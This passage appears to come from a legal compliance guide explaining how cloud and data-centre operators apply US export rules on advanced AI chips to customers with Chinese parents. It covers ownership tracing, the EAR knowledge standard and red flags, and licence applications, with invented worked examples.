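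The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it through 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will return about five weeks before the 90-day period for existing data-centre services ends.

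| | Section 744.24 | Affiliates rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant owner | The ultimate parent | Parties on the Entity List and certain other lists |
| Share of ownership | BIS gives no percentage | 50% or more, adding such owners together |
| Does the headquarters matter? | Yes | No |
| What needs a licence | Chips for data centres that supply more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to listed-country customers | Deliveries of items that the owner itself could not receive without a licence |
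| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |

A company can fall under section 744.24 but not the affiliates rule, or the reverse. If a Beijing company that is on no US list owns all of a Canadian start-up, the start-up is a listed-country customer, but the affiliates rule would not cover it. If a Dubai company on the Entity List owns half of a Turkish company, the affiliates rule would cover the Turkish company once the rule was back in force. Section 744.24 would not cover the Turkish company unless it had a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country.

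Screening software alone won't establish where a customer and its ultimate parent are based, because it usually compares the customer's name with the US government's Consolidated Screening List of restricted parties. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, BIS told exporters that the list was no longer exhaustive and that they should screen separately for affiliates. The list is even less help for section 744.24, since most companies headquartered in China are on no restricted list. The operator therefore has to trace ownership itself. In commentary on the May guidance, Crowell & Moring advises suppliers to do this for all customers, regardless of where they operate.

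### A procedure for checking customers

Commerce has already drafted a system for identifying cloud customers, though mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented processing, storage and networks) to run customer identification programmes. Each provider would have collected a customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have identified the customer's beneficial owners (individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it). The provider would then have verified this information, with documents or by other means, and followed written procedures for customers it could not verify.

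Commerce had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration left office in January 2025, and a proposed rule imposes no duties. An operator should check the Federal Register for any later action, but can use the programme as a model in the meantime, with two changes. Section 744.24 depends on a customer's ultimate parent and where it is run from, so the operator needs to identify these rather than the individuals behind the customer. The operator also needs to distinguish between foreign countries, whereas the proposal was meant to separate foreign customers from American ones.

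Adapted in this way, the procedure has seven steps:

1. **Ask the customer.** The operator needs the full legal name and registration number, the address of the head office, and the city where the chief executive and other senior managers work. It also needs a chart of every company between the customer and its ultimate parent, with percentages, and a description of any agreement that gives someone else control. The customer should say who will use the computing power and who will pay for it. A director or senior officer should sign the answers.
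2. **Confirm that the company exists.** An extract from the official company register shows the legal name, the registered address and usually the directors.
3. **Follow the ownership upwards.** The operator repeats the check for each company in the chart until it reaches one that no other company controls. Each link needs its own document, such as a register extract, an annual return or audited accounts.
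4. **Find both headquarters.** Annual reports and stock-exchange filings normally give the address of the main executive office. For a private company, the operator can ask for a tax-residence certificate, the lease of the head office and a list of where the senior managers live.
5. **Compare the answers with the operator's own information.** Invoices, login records and support requests may point to a different country. (What the operator must do about such a warning sign is a matter for the next section.)
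6. **Decide and write down the reason.** The result is "listed-country customer", "not a listed-country customer" or "unresolved". It is prudent to put unresolved customers in the count.
7. **Repeat the check.** Once a year is reasonable for large customers, and the operator should also check before renewing a contract or granting a large increase in capacity.

Company registers vary in how much they show about owners. The registers in Singapore and Malaysia sell extracts that name a private company's shareholders, and Hong Kong companies name theirs in annual returns. Britain's Companies House register is free and identifies people who hold more than 25% of a company. China's National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System lists the shareholders of many Chinese companies, but only in Chinese. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands do not open shareholder registers to the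 general public, and Delaware does not collect shareholders' names when a company forms. For companies in those places, the operator can ask for a copy of the shareholder register certified by the company's registered agent, the local firm that handles its official paperwork.

A free international database of Legal Entity Identifiers is a good cross-check. It lists a company's headquarters address separately from its legal address, and often names the ultimate parent that consolidates its accounts. But companies supply the information themselves and can decline to name a parent for several permitted reasons, so a blank entry doesn't show that a company has no parent.

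A yearly check would be too slow to catch a takeover. The contract should require the customer to tell the operator when the customer or any of its parent companies agrees to a change of control. Buyers and sellers often sign months before they complete a sale, so notice at signing gives the operator time to reduce the customer's capacity or apply for a licence.

Not every account needs all seven steps. If a data centre has no links to other sites and all its covered chips together come to 12,000,000 TPP or less, it can't exceed the threshold whoever its customers are. A larger operator can treat its small accounts as a group. If 500 customers with unverified parents can use at most 50 H100s between them at any one time, the operator can add those chips' full 791,600 TPP to the count instead of investigating each customer. It would still have to screen the customers' names, since parties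 under sanctions or on the Entity List raise separate problems however small the account.

### Tracing a customer from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen

In this invented example, a software company in Kuala Lumpur asks an independent operator in Nagoya for 900 H100s. The customer accurately describes itself as "a Malaysian company with a Singaporean parent". The operator asks for the full ownership chart and checks each link.

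| Company | Largest owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, Kuala Lumpur | Singapore company, 100% | Malaysian register |
| Singapore company | Cayman company, 70% | Singapore register |
| Cayman company | Hong Kong company, 60% | Certified shareholder register |
| Hong Kong company | Shenzhen company, 100% | Hong Kong annual return |
| Shenzhen company | Two founders, 55% and 45% | Chinese register |

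Employees own the other 30% of the Singapore company, and American venture-capital funds own the other 40% of the Cayman company. Neither group can veto how the companies are run. The Shenzhen company is the ultimate parent, because its owners are individuals and no other company controls it. Its annual report lists its head office in Shenzhen, where its chief executive works.

The operator could have reached the wrong answer by stopping its check too early. If it had stopped at the Singapore company, the result would have matched the customer's own description. It might also have stopped at the Cayman company, because that company's shareholder register isn't public and it has respectable American investors.

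The Shenzhen company controls the Hong Kong company, which controls the Cayman company, and so on down to the customer in Kuala Lumpur. The Shenzhen company's board can therefore decide what the customer does with the chips, even though the company would receive only 42% of the customer's profits. The cloud operator could also have missed this control by multiplying the shares along the chain (100% × 70% × 60% × 100%) and treating the resulting 42% as a minority stake.

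The customer is therefore a listed-country customer. Its 900 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 14,248,800, so the operator needs a licence before it provides them. It could instead offer 757 chips without a licence, provided it has no other listed-country customers to count towards the total. If the customer had refused to produce the Cayman register, it would have remained unresolved, and the operator should not have gone ahead without a licence because the request exceeded the threshold. If the Shenzhen company were also on the Entity List, the affiliates rule would apply to the Malaysian customer through the same ownership chain once the suspension ended, because each holding in the chain is above 50%.

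### Customers that are hard to place

Some AI companies founded in China have moved their head offices to Singapore, as the AI agent developer Manus did in 2025. The rule is written in the present tense, so a company's origins do not make it a listed-country customer if the move is real. Suppose a robotics developer has moved its chief executive, finance director and 30 other staff to Singapore, and the group's top company now makes its decisions there. Under the nerve-centre approach, the developer is headquartered in Singapore, even if its founders are Chinese citizens and 400 of its engineers still work in Hangzhou.

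If a developer moves its parent company to Singapore but its engineers stay in Hangzhou, the engineers probably work for a Chinese subsidiary with its own head office there. If they will use the chips, the computing power goes to an entity headquartered in China, despite the parent's move. The operator should ask for the date of the move, evidence of where the senior managers now live, and a breakdown of how many chips each subsidiary will use. If the developer can't separate use in Singapore from use in Hangzhou, the operator should count all of it as use by the Chinese subsidiary.

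A joint venture in Seoul owned half by a Shanghai company and half by a Korean one may have no parent in the accounting sense, because neither owner can direct it alone. The operator should read the shareholders' agreement to see who appoints the chief executive and who breaks a tied board vote. If the Shanghai company has either power, there is a good case for treating it as the parent. If control really is equal, the joint venture appears to fall outside the headquarters tests, but relying on that interpretation for a large contract would be risky.

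A similar difficulty arises if three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a customer. The affiliates rule would add their shares together if all three were on the Entity List. But "ultimate parent" is singular, and BIS has not said it adds owners together for this test, so the better reading is probably that the customer has no parent in China unless the three have agreed to vote together. An operator in either situation can ask BIS for an advisory opinion and include the customer in its higher total while it waits.

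**Control by contract.** Many large Chinese internet groups control their operating companies through contracts instead of shares, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in their industry. A Cayman company sells shares to foreign investors and controls the Chinese operating company through agreements over its profits and management. It is rarely hard to tell where these groups are based, since their managers usually run the whole structure from a Chinese city.

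A Singapore start-up is harder to classify if it has no Chinese shareholders but has signed an agreement letting a Hangzhou company choose its managers and take most of its profits. It is arguably not a listed-country customer, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) includes no separate control test in its description of the section 744.24 licence requirement. BIS did include one in its January 2026 policy, which required chip-testing laboratories to have a US headquarters and also not to be "under the control of" a listed-country company. But "parent" can include a company that controls another by contract, and BIS expressly mentions control in its demand for due diligence. The start-up may also be buying the computing power "for" the Hangzhou company, in which case its own status hardly matters. An operator that finds such an agreement should count the start-up as a listed-country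 customer.

In a typical private investment fund, a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners put in most of the money and have little say. If such a fund owns 80% of a Tokyo company, control most naturally lies with the general partner. The Tokyo company would therefore be a listed-country customer if the fund were run from Hong Kong, which counts as China, but not if it were run from California, even if a Chinese insurer had supplied a third of the fund's money as a limited partner. The operator should still ask whether the insurer has a side agreement with extra rights, such as a seat on the Tokyo company's board. The fund's accounts are less helpful than usual, since many funds value the companies they own as investments instead of consolidating them.

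A Chinese student in Toronto who rents eight chips on a personal account has no headquarters or parent company. BIS refers to an "entity" or "companies", so the student's use doesn't appear to count. If the student were working for a Shanghai start-up, the computing power would be for the start-up, and the answer would be different. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 758 H100s needed to pass the threshold would cost more than $36,000 a day. Very few people spend that much on a private project, so an operator should ask anyone with a large personal account who is paying and who will own the results.

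### How a wrong answer comes to light

Section 744.24 is too new to have an enforcement history, but a mistake could surface when a supplier checks the operator's customers. Suppose the operator in Nagoya had stopped tracing its customer's ownership at Singapore, classified the customer as Singaporean and supplied the 900 chips from January 2027. In June the operator orders more servers. The supplier asks who the data centre's largest customers are, does its own research and finds the Kuala Lumpur company listed as a subsidiary in the Shenzhen company's annual report. By then the operator has been over the threshold for five months without a licence.

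The customer's own conduct may also reveal where its parent is based. Its engineers may publish a research paper under the Shenzhen company's name and describe the cluster they used. If the group applies to sell shares to the public, its prospectus will probably set out the ownership chain and may describe its main computing contracts. A finance department may start paying the invoices from a bank in Shenzhen.

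The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can find errors by comparing what different companies tell it. Under the January 2026 policy, a chip supplier certifies facts that come partly from the data centre, including the list of remote users. BIS says it "will routinely confirm" the relevant parts of those certifications by any method it considers appropriate. If one data centre lists a company as having a Chinese parent and another has told its supplier that the same company is Singaporean, BIS has reason to ask about the discrepancy.

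An operator that discovers the mistake first should stop the customer from adding capacity, work out when the count passed 12,000,000, and get legal advice before continuing the service. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security directs companies to section 764.5 of the EAR, which explains how to report a possible violation voluntarily. The operator should also recheck other customers that the same employee or software approved, because those checks may also have stopped one company short of the ultimate parent.

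## What an operator is taken to know, and how to handle warning signs

Even a careful ownership check can leave an operator unsure who its customer is. Section 744.24 applies only where there is "knowledge", which under the EAR does not require certainty. So an operator can "know" that a customer belongs to a Shenzhen group without having been told.

### The definition of knowledge

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines "knowledge", along with variants such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe". The plainest form is positive knowledge, which means knowing that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. An operator that has signed a contract to supply a Shanghai developer with 800 H100s has positive knowledge before any of the chips run.

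A company also has knowledge if it is aware of "a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur. The definition does not specify how high the probability must be. Suppose a customer in Seoul refuses to name its parent, a Shenzhen company pays its invoices, and its support requests come from that company's email domain. The operator has no document that names the parent, but it would struggle to argue that it was unaware of a high probability.

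BIS can seldom prove directly what a company was aware of, so the definition lets it infer awareness from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or from "willful avoidance of facts". An account manager disregards a fact if he has an email from the customer mentioning "our head office in Hangzhou" but enters Singapore on the form. A company avoids facts if it tells its sales staff not to ask for ownership charts on large orders. BIS could treat that company as having known who its customer's parent was, even if it never found out.

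An operator that acts honestly and competently but still makes a mistake appears to fall outside the definition of "knowledge". Carelessness is less clear, because "reason to know" could be read to include whatever a sensible company would have worked out. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition and replacing "high probability" with a lower test, "more likely than not". The current definition contains neither change, which gives a careless operator some argument that it lacked knowledge. But that argument is weak if the operator skipped the due diligence that BIS now expects.

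Section 744.24 applies only if an operator knows both that a customer is a listed-country customer and that the computing power going to such customers exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The operator will nearly always have positive knowledge of the amount, since it allocates the chips itself. Most disputes about knowledge will therefore concern who the customer is, or whether chips that the operator left out of the count really run a recommender system.

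### When BIS tests knowledge

Morrison Foerster notes that a supplier's knowledge matters at the time of its transaction. For an operator whose chips are already installed, the equivalent moment is the change of use, when the data centre begins to supply more than the threshold.

The better reading of section 744.24 is that the knowledge test also applies to later changes of use, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduces the whole section as a control that applies when there is knowledge. But where BIS explains later changes of use, it doesn't repeat the word "knowledge". It says that the owner, operator or other party making the transfer "will be required to obtain a license". This could be read as a stricter rule under which even a deceived operator is in breach, so an operator shouldn't rely on the better reading more than it has to.

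A cloud service also differs from a shipment because the operator can learn new facts while still supplying it. Suppose this time that the Nagoya operator supplying 900 H100s to a customer in Kuala Lumpur traced the ownership properly, but the customer gave it a forged Cayman register. The operator discovers the forgery in June. It probably lacked knowledge from January until then, but continuing to supply the 900 chips without a licence would be a knowing breach. It could cut the customer back below the threshold, but the forgery is good reason to end the service altogether.

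### General Prohibition Ten

The tenth general prohibition in the EAR, section 736.2(b)(10), forbids anyone to sell, transfer, finance, buy, store, use, lend, dispose of, transport or otherwise service an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has broken the rules in dealing with it, or is about to or plans to. No licence exception overrides this prohibition.

Suppose an operator in Bangkok buys 40 second-hand H100 servers and finds out a month later that the seller had smuggled them. The operator did nothing wrong when it bought them, but now that it knows, it may not use, sell or even store them. Under section 764.5 of the EAR, a company can ask BIS for permission to do things that this prohibition would otherwise bar.

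The prohibition also applies to companies that never own a chip. According to the law firm Davis Polk's description of BIS guidance, BIS can attribute knowledge to a bank that finances a transaction despite red flags. By the same reasoning, a maintenance contractor that knows a data centre is over the threshold without a licence takes a risk each time it repairs one of the chips involved.

When BIS publishes what it knows, a whole industry can be taken to know it too. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on how General Prohibition Ten applies to advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, which it considered likely to have involved violations. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, that guidance "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". An operator that installs such chips would find it hard to claim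 that it did not know about the likely violations.

General Prohibition Ten helps explain the relief that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave bona fide operators in May 2026. BIS let them continue use, storage, disposal and servicing, all of which the prohibition forbids, although BIS did not mention it by name. The relief would not help the operator in Bangkok, whose problem is smuggling.

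### Red flags and the duty to inquire

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, explains how a company should behave under the knowledge standard. If a company sees no red flags and the EAR impose no express requirement, it has no duty to verify or "go behind" what a customer tells it.

A company that sees a red flag must ask about the end use, the end user or the destination, and reconsider everything it knows in light of the answers. If the answers explain the flag, it may go ahead. If they don't and it goes ahead anyway, it risks being treated as having known of a violation. A company that still has concerns must either drop the transaction or send all the relevant information to BIS, normally as a licence application, and wait for a response.

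BIS also forbids "self-blinding", or cutting off information that would reach the company in the normal course of business. Its example is a sales force that tells customers not to discuss the end use. A cloud company could do the same by deleting the headquarters question from its sign-up form, or by switching off its login records after they began to show addresses in Shanghai. Self-blinding does not protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor.

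What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. For example, a support engineer may learn while chatting with a customer about a failed job that the customer's model belongs to a group in Beijing. If the engineer doesn't know this matters and has nobody to tell, BIS may regard the lack of a procedure as self-blinding in itself.

The remote-access rule requires due diligence on ownership and control, so an operator can no longer accept a customer's account of its parent companies just because nothing looks odd. For other matters, such as what the customer intends to compute, the duty to inquire still seems to begin with a red flag, as it did under the older approach.

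Most of the 29 flags in the supplement concern shipped goods, and some, such as an abnormal shipping route, have no obvious equivalent in a cloud service. The first four flags in the table below are easier to adapt to cloud services. The last two come from BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The cloud examples and the suggested evidence are illustrations.

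| BIS's warning sign | How an operator might meet it | Evidence that could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to discuss the end use | A customer wants 600 chips and describes the work only as "AI" | A technical plan that fits a cluster of that size |
| A product that doesn't fit the buyer's business | A furniture importer orders a training cluster | A contract showing whom the importer is working for |
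| Little or no business background | A company formed last month orders $1 million of computing a month | Proof of who funds it and who manages it |
| Refusal of routine installation or training | A first-time customer declines all technical help | References from another cloud company it has used |
| English and other-language websites that differ | The English site gives a Singapore head office and the Chinese site gives Hangzhou | Proof of where the senior managers work |
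| A headquarters or parent that the supplier can't locate | The ownership chart has a blank box at the top | A certified shareholder register |

A warning sign doesn't have to be on a BIS list to count. BIS describes its lists as illustrative, and gives telephone numbers that companies can call if they aren't sure whether something is a warning sign.

### Warning signs about data centres themselves

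BIS wrote the May 2025 guidance mainly for companies that sell chips, so an operator is often the customer under suspicion. Two of its eleven flags are about data centres and cloud companies. A supplier should be wary if a data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers it has ordered, or if a cloud company in any country "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

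An operator with one small customer from Shanghai can't truthfully give that second assurance, even though section 744.24 allows it to serve that customer without a licence. A model statement that BIS recommends has the same problem, because in it the cloud company attests that it isn't providing advanced chips for training AI models on behalf of companies headquartered in listed countries. The operator should not sign either one. It can instead give the supplier a statement of the aggregate TPP that it supplies to listed-country customers and how it worked out the figure, so that the supplier can apply section 744.24.

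BIS also advises suppliers to examine data centres more closely if they have infrastructure for more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips, and to visit sites or send independent auditors. Small operators can still pass the threshold with far less than 10 megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so the 95 servers needed to pass it use less than 1 megawatt before cooling.

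The guidance also covers "catch-all" controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, which have no TPP threshold and which an operator could easily overlook after November 2026. BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on the same day, describing it as an update to earlier advisory opinions, that listed activities that may require a licence because they help to train AI models. One is changing how a cloud company's existing chips are used, if there is knowledge that the cloud company will train a model for a company headquartered in a listed country and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

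"U.S. persons", including American companies and citizens, may also need a licence to provide any support or service for such training. A service provided from a data centre inside the United States can therefore require a licence even if no chip leaves the country. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* advises companies to read "for or on behalf of" in the policy as "directly or indirectly". It also notes BIS's warning that foreign companies may be added to the Entity List for training such models even if they have not violated the EAR.

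The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a red flag for cloud providers, number 28 in the supplement. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists it among several changes the rule made. The flag arose when a provider helped train an AI model whose weights fell under ECCN 4E091 for a company headquartered outside the United States and a short list of allies. The provider had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

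That flag no longer applies. The remote-access rule removes ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster reports, so no model's weights can meet the flag's condition. The rule also amends Part 732, where the flag appears. Copies of the supplement from before November 2026 still include the flag, and an operator whose compliance manual quotes it should replace that page.

In its summary of the remote-access rule, BIS refers to due diligence on customers and their owners but names no new red flag, so the May 2025 list remains the most specific guide to what might look suspicious in a data centre. Operators should still read the amended supplement, because BIS can add a flag there without changing section 744.24.

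### From a red flag to a written decision

BIS leaves companies to design their own procedures. A workable one for an operator might run as follows:

1. Whoever notices the flag reports it the same day to a named person outside the sales team. Automatic alerts, such as one for a change of payer, go to the same person.
2. That person puts the transaction on hold. For a new order, the operator provides nothing yet. For a running service, it refuses any increase, and works out whether it would be over the threshold if the suspicion were true. If it would be, it should reduce the service or suspend it.
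3. The reviewer writes down what the flag might mean, in a form that evidence can answer. "Is any of this computing for the Hangzhou company?" is more useful than "Is this customer suspicious?"
4. The reviewer asks the customer, then checks the reply against something the customer doesn't control, such as a public register, the operator's own logs or a bank's confirmation.
5. The reviewer looks at the whole file again, including older oddities that seemed harmless on their own.
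6. A senior person who earns nothing from the sale approves the transaction, refuses it or sends it to BIS.
7. The file records the flag, the questions, the evidence, the decision, the reason for it and what would reopen the matter.

The second step is the hardest to adapt from ordinary exporting. An exporter can hold goods in a warehouse, but a cloud customer may lose weeks of work if the operator stops a training run without warning. The contract should therefore let the operator freeze or reduce a service during an inquiry and, where the law allows, require the operator to give the customer enough notice to save its work.

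An operator can sometimes include an unidentified customer in the count instead of investigating who owns it. But including the customer does not resolve a suspicion that it is working for a military intelligence agency.

### A request that the operator can approve

A drug-discovery company in Helsinki rents 200 H200s from an operator in Oslo and asks for 800. The operator has established that the company is run from Helsinki and has no parent. But a reviewer notices that many of the company's logins came from Suzhou, in China, for three weeks in January, and that one account belongs to someone at a laboratory there.

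If the computing is partly for the laboratory, some of it is going to a Chinese company. 800 H200s come to 12,665,600 TPP. The operator puts the increase on hold. It leaves the existing 200 chips running because they come to only 3,166,400 TPP and the operator has no listed-country customers.

The company sends the contract and explains that the laboratory makes and tests molecules designed by the company's model. The laboratory earns a fixed fee and the Finnish company owns the results. Two Finnish chemists were visiting in January, and their travel records match the logins. The third account belongs to a laboratory technician who uploads test results. The operator's logs confirm that he has used file storage and has never run a job on the chips.

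The explanation holds up, but the technician's account could have run jobs. The operator asks the company to replace it with one that reaches only the storage, and then approves the increase. The note on file is short:

> On 4 February 2027, we approved the customer's increase to 800 H200s. The logins from Suzhou between 11 and 29 January came from two Finnish staff visiting a contract laboratory, and their travel records match. According to our logs, one laboratory technician uploaded results and ran no jobs. The customer owns all results under clause 9 of the contract and is not a listed-country customer. We will reopen the review if laboratory staff receive computing accounts.

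### A request that the operator should refuse

A marketing agency in Dubai, formed eight months ago, asks an operator in Osaka for 512 B200s, with a combined TPP of 18,432,000. It offers to pay for six months in advance, almost $9 million at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour. It doesn't want help setting up the cluster. The company register lists one owner, an individual who lives in Dubai, so an operator that checked only ownership would clear the agency.

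The size of the order doesn't fit a young marketing agency, and the advance payment and refusal of help add to the doubt. When the operator asks who will use the chips, the agency says its clients are confidential and offers a signed statement that none of them is Chinese. Asked for a technical contact, it names an engineer who until recently led model training at a Beijing company on the Entity List. BIS treats overlap between a new customer's technical leadership and a listed company as a separate red flag.

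The signed statement doesn't resolve these concerns. A company may normally rely on what its customer says, but it must check when there are red flags, and this customer has refused to provide anything the operator could check. The operator now has good reason to think the agency is renting on behalf of someone else, quite possibly in China.

The operator should refuse the whole order and record why. A salesperson might suggest offering 333 B200s instead, which at 11,988,000 TPP would be under the threshold even if the real user were Chinese, but this would deal only with section 744.24 and not with the catch-all controls. The operator couldn't usefully apply for a licence either, because it doesn't know whom to name as the user. It should also give the names of the agency, its owner and the engineer to its other sales offices, because the same people may come back with four smaller orders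 from four new companies.

### What an operator can see

Operators know what is in a customer's contract, who pays, how many chips the customer reserves and uses, the time and apparent location of each login, and what the customer writes in support requests. Some of this information can be unreliable. For example, if an engineer in Shenzhen connects through a private network in Singapore, the login will appear to come from Singapore.

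How much an operator can see of a customer's work depends on the service. If the operator rents out bare machines, the customer installs the software and holds the passwords. The operator sees electricity use, temperature and the volume of network traffic, and can often guess from these that a large training run is under way, but not what the model is or who will own it. If the operator manages the cluster, its scheduling software also records when each job starts and how many chips it uses. If it hosts a model and charges by the query, the questions and answers pass through its systems, although contracts and privacy law may limit whether it can read or keep them. Some chips can also encrypt data while they process it, so the operator cannot read it.

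The knowledge standard does not appear to require an operator to inspect workloads. The definition refers to disregarding known facts and to avoiding facts, and BIS describes self-blinding as cutting off information that arrives in the normal course of business. An operator of bare machines that has never been able to read its customers' files isn't cutting off any information. But it must use the information it does have. If its billing department sees a payer in Shenzhen every month, its compliance team can't ignore that on the grounds that it looks only at contracts.

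Some monitoring is hard to avoid in practice. An operator has to measure capacity because the threshold depends on it. If it leaves recommender chips out of the count, it needs a way to notice when the customer uses them for something else. If it approves a request on a condition, as the operator in Oslo did, it has to check that the customer keeps to the condition.

This approach gives operators a reason not to build better monitoring, because an operator that learns more is taken to know more and has more warning signs it must not disregard. The ban on self-blinding covers switching a tool off much more clearly than it covers never buying one. BIS could narrow this gap by considering what similar companies usually know. It already does something like this in one of its flags, which applies when the ultimate owner or user is uncertain. BIS says this flag matters particularly for items where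 a supplier "would typically" have the information, such as advanced computing items.

### Whether the standard is too vague for cloud services

Exporters' lawyers complained about the definition of knowledge long before it applied to data centres. Export Law Blog, discussing BIS's charges against the company Amplifier Research, objected that the definition doesn't address when a company knows something, and asked whether every employee's knowledge counts. GW Thompson Law questioned whether an outside tip-off, which the recipient may not have read, is enough to show that an exporter "knew" its actions were illegal.

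Scale makes these problems worse. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, ten of which are hiding a Chinese parent company, and an automatic check flags eight of those ten and 1% of the rest. The check will produce about 108 alerts, 100 of them about innocent customers, so each flagged customer has roughly a 7% chance of hiding a Chinese parent. That is far below a "high probability" in the ordinary sense, but if BIS would regard each alert as a red flag, the company has to make 108 inquiries. If it ignores all the alerts, BIS may infer that it was avoiding the facts about the eight customers that were hiding a parent.

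The usual reply is that companies have been subject to this standard for decades. According to an article on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, "high probability" has been in the EAR since 1996. It has been in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials, since 1988. There it applies to bribes that companies pay through agents, where the company also tends not to see the payment. Carlson and Huneke (2025) argue that the EAR's definition looks intricate but is clear once understood.

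BIS also applies the standard to companies that don't ship goods. Banks process enormous numbers of payments and rarely see the goods involved, but BIS still recommends that they review their customers and, "where appropriate, customers' customers" against lists of companies that have sent sensitive goods to Russia. Banks can buy those lists or get them free. There is no comparable list of companies with a parent in China, so a cloud company has to do more of the checking itself.

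The threshold makes the objection much weaker for operators that rent out whole servers. Most operators can investigate every customer big enough to exceed the threshold alone, and they can count the smaller accounts together if there is room under it. The objection is stronger for companies that sell through resellers or host models for thousands of users, because their total may be large and they may know very little about who is behind it.

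A safe harbour would help those companies most. In its 2004 proposal to change the definition, the Bureau of Industry and Security also offered to protect companies from liability for "knowledge" if they followed set steps. The "Know Your Customer" guidance contains no such protection today, so an operator that follows every step has good evidence of good faith but no guarantee of protection. Companies that want a safe harbour for cloud services have until 19 January 2027 to ask for it in their comments on the remote-access rule.

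## Getting a licence and working under its conditions

BIS designed its licences for shipments. Applicants have to list items, a recipient and a value, whereas a cloud contract specifies a customer, a number of chips and a monthly price. An operator whose aggregate TPP exceeds 12,000,000, or soon will, therefore has to describe its service as a delivery or a change of use before BIS can approve it.

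### Who applies, and what the licence covers

When a data centre orders new chips, the supplier normally applies for the export licence. Under part 748 of the EAR, only a person in the United States can apply for a licence to export from there. A Californian seller would therefore apply for the licence to ship chips to a data centre in Osaka, using information from the data centre's operator. Foreign companies can apply for licences for reexports and in-country transfers.

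If the chips are already in place and their use changes, the duty to apply for a licence falls on the owner, the operator or another transferor, but the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't say which should apply first when these are different companies. The operator is the natural applicant, because it decides who uses the chips and has most of the information needed. Its contracts with the chips' owner should make it responsible for applying, or each company may assume that the other has done so.

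A BIS licence ordinarily authorises only the transaction, or series of transactions, that the application describes. It covers particular chips, parties and uses. It doesn't give a data centre general permission to serve listed-country customers, and a customer can't take it to another operator. For example, an operator in Osaka might hold a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai developer. The licence probably wouldn't cover any of the following:

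- The developer asks for 1,200 chips.
- A second Shanghai company asks for 50. (If BIS counts each customer separately, this one needs no licence.)
- A supplier delivers more servers to the same data centre. The supplier appears to need its own licence, whoever will use them.

An operator should ask at the start for the most capacity the customer is likely to need and name every subsidiary that will use it.

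### What goes into an application

Applicants file through SNAP-R, the online system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS accepts paper forms in a few cases, such as when a company has made no more than one submission in the past year. A first-time applicant might qualify, but online filing makes it easier to answer questions quickly.

BIS estimated in January 2026 that a submission takes 29.7 minutes. That may be fair for the form itself, but a cloud operator will spend far longer on the attachments. It should include:

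- the address of the data centre, who owns it, and any connections to other sites
- the model, ECCN, number and TPP of the chips, with the aggregate
- each listed-country customer's headquarters, ultimate parent and ownership chart
- what the customer will compute, who will own the results and how long the service will last
- how the operator will cap the service, detect misuse and cut off access

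This list is a suggestion. The remote-access rule amends part 748, so an applicant should check the new text, especially Supplement No. 2, which sets special requirements for certain types of application.

### How officials review it, and how long they take

Part 750 of the EAR gives BIS nine days to make its first checks and refer an application to other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy. Treasury, whose officials helped write the remote-access rule, is not one of the usual reviewers. Those departments that receive the application have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case can go to a committee of officials, then to more senior ones, and in theory to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days from the date BIS registers the application, but some delays don't count, such as the time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to answer a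 question.

BIS can approve the application, usually with conditions, or deny it. It can also return the application without action, for instance because the applicant doesn't need a licence. Before denying an application, BIS normally sends a letter explaining its reasons, and the applicant has 20 days to reply.

Officials review licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. Given BIS's concern about military and intelligence uses, a bank that wants to train a fraud detector probably has a better chance than a general-purpose model developer with a defence contract. But the rule is less than three weeks old, so there is no track record yet.

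There is also little recent evidence on how long BIS takes to process licence applications. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands were stuck at BIS, and that an American official had called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The same report said BIS took 38 days on average in fiscal year 2023. BIS may have cleared the backlog since, but an operator would be unwise to plan on 38 days for a new kind of application that several departments will want to discuss.

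### The 90-day window

Data centres that were already over the threshold before 19 November 2026 must "obtain" a licence by 17 February 2027, so on BIS's wording, filing an application by then isn't enough. If officials take their full 90 days, only applications that BIS registered on 19 November itself are certain to get an answer in time. An application registered on 7 December could take until 7 March. Most operators should therefore decide now what they will do if BIS hasn't replied by 17 February.

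The window, which Morrison Foerster locates in section 744.24(b)(3), is also limited to services that were already over the threshold. An operator that signed a large contract in October for a service starting in January has to get its licence first, as does one that takes a customer from 700 H100s to 800 in December. If an operator was already over the threshold, the window seems to protect the existing service but not an increase.

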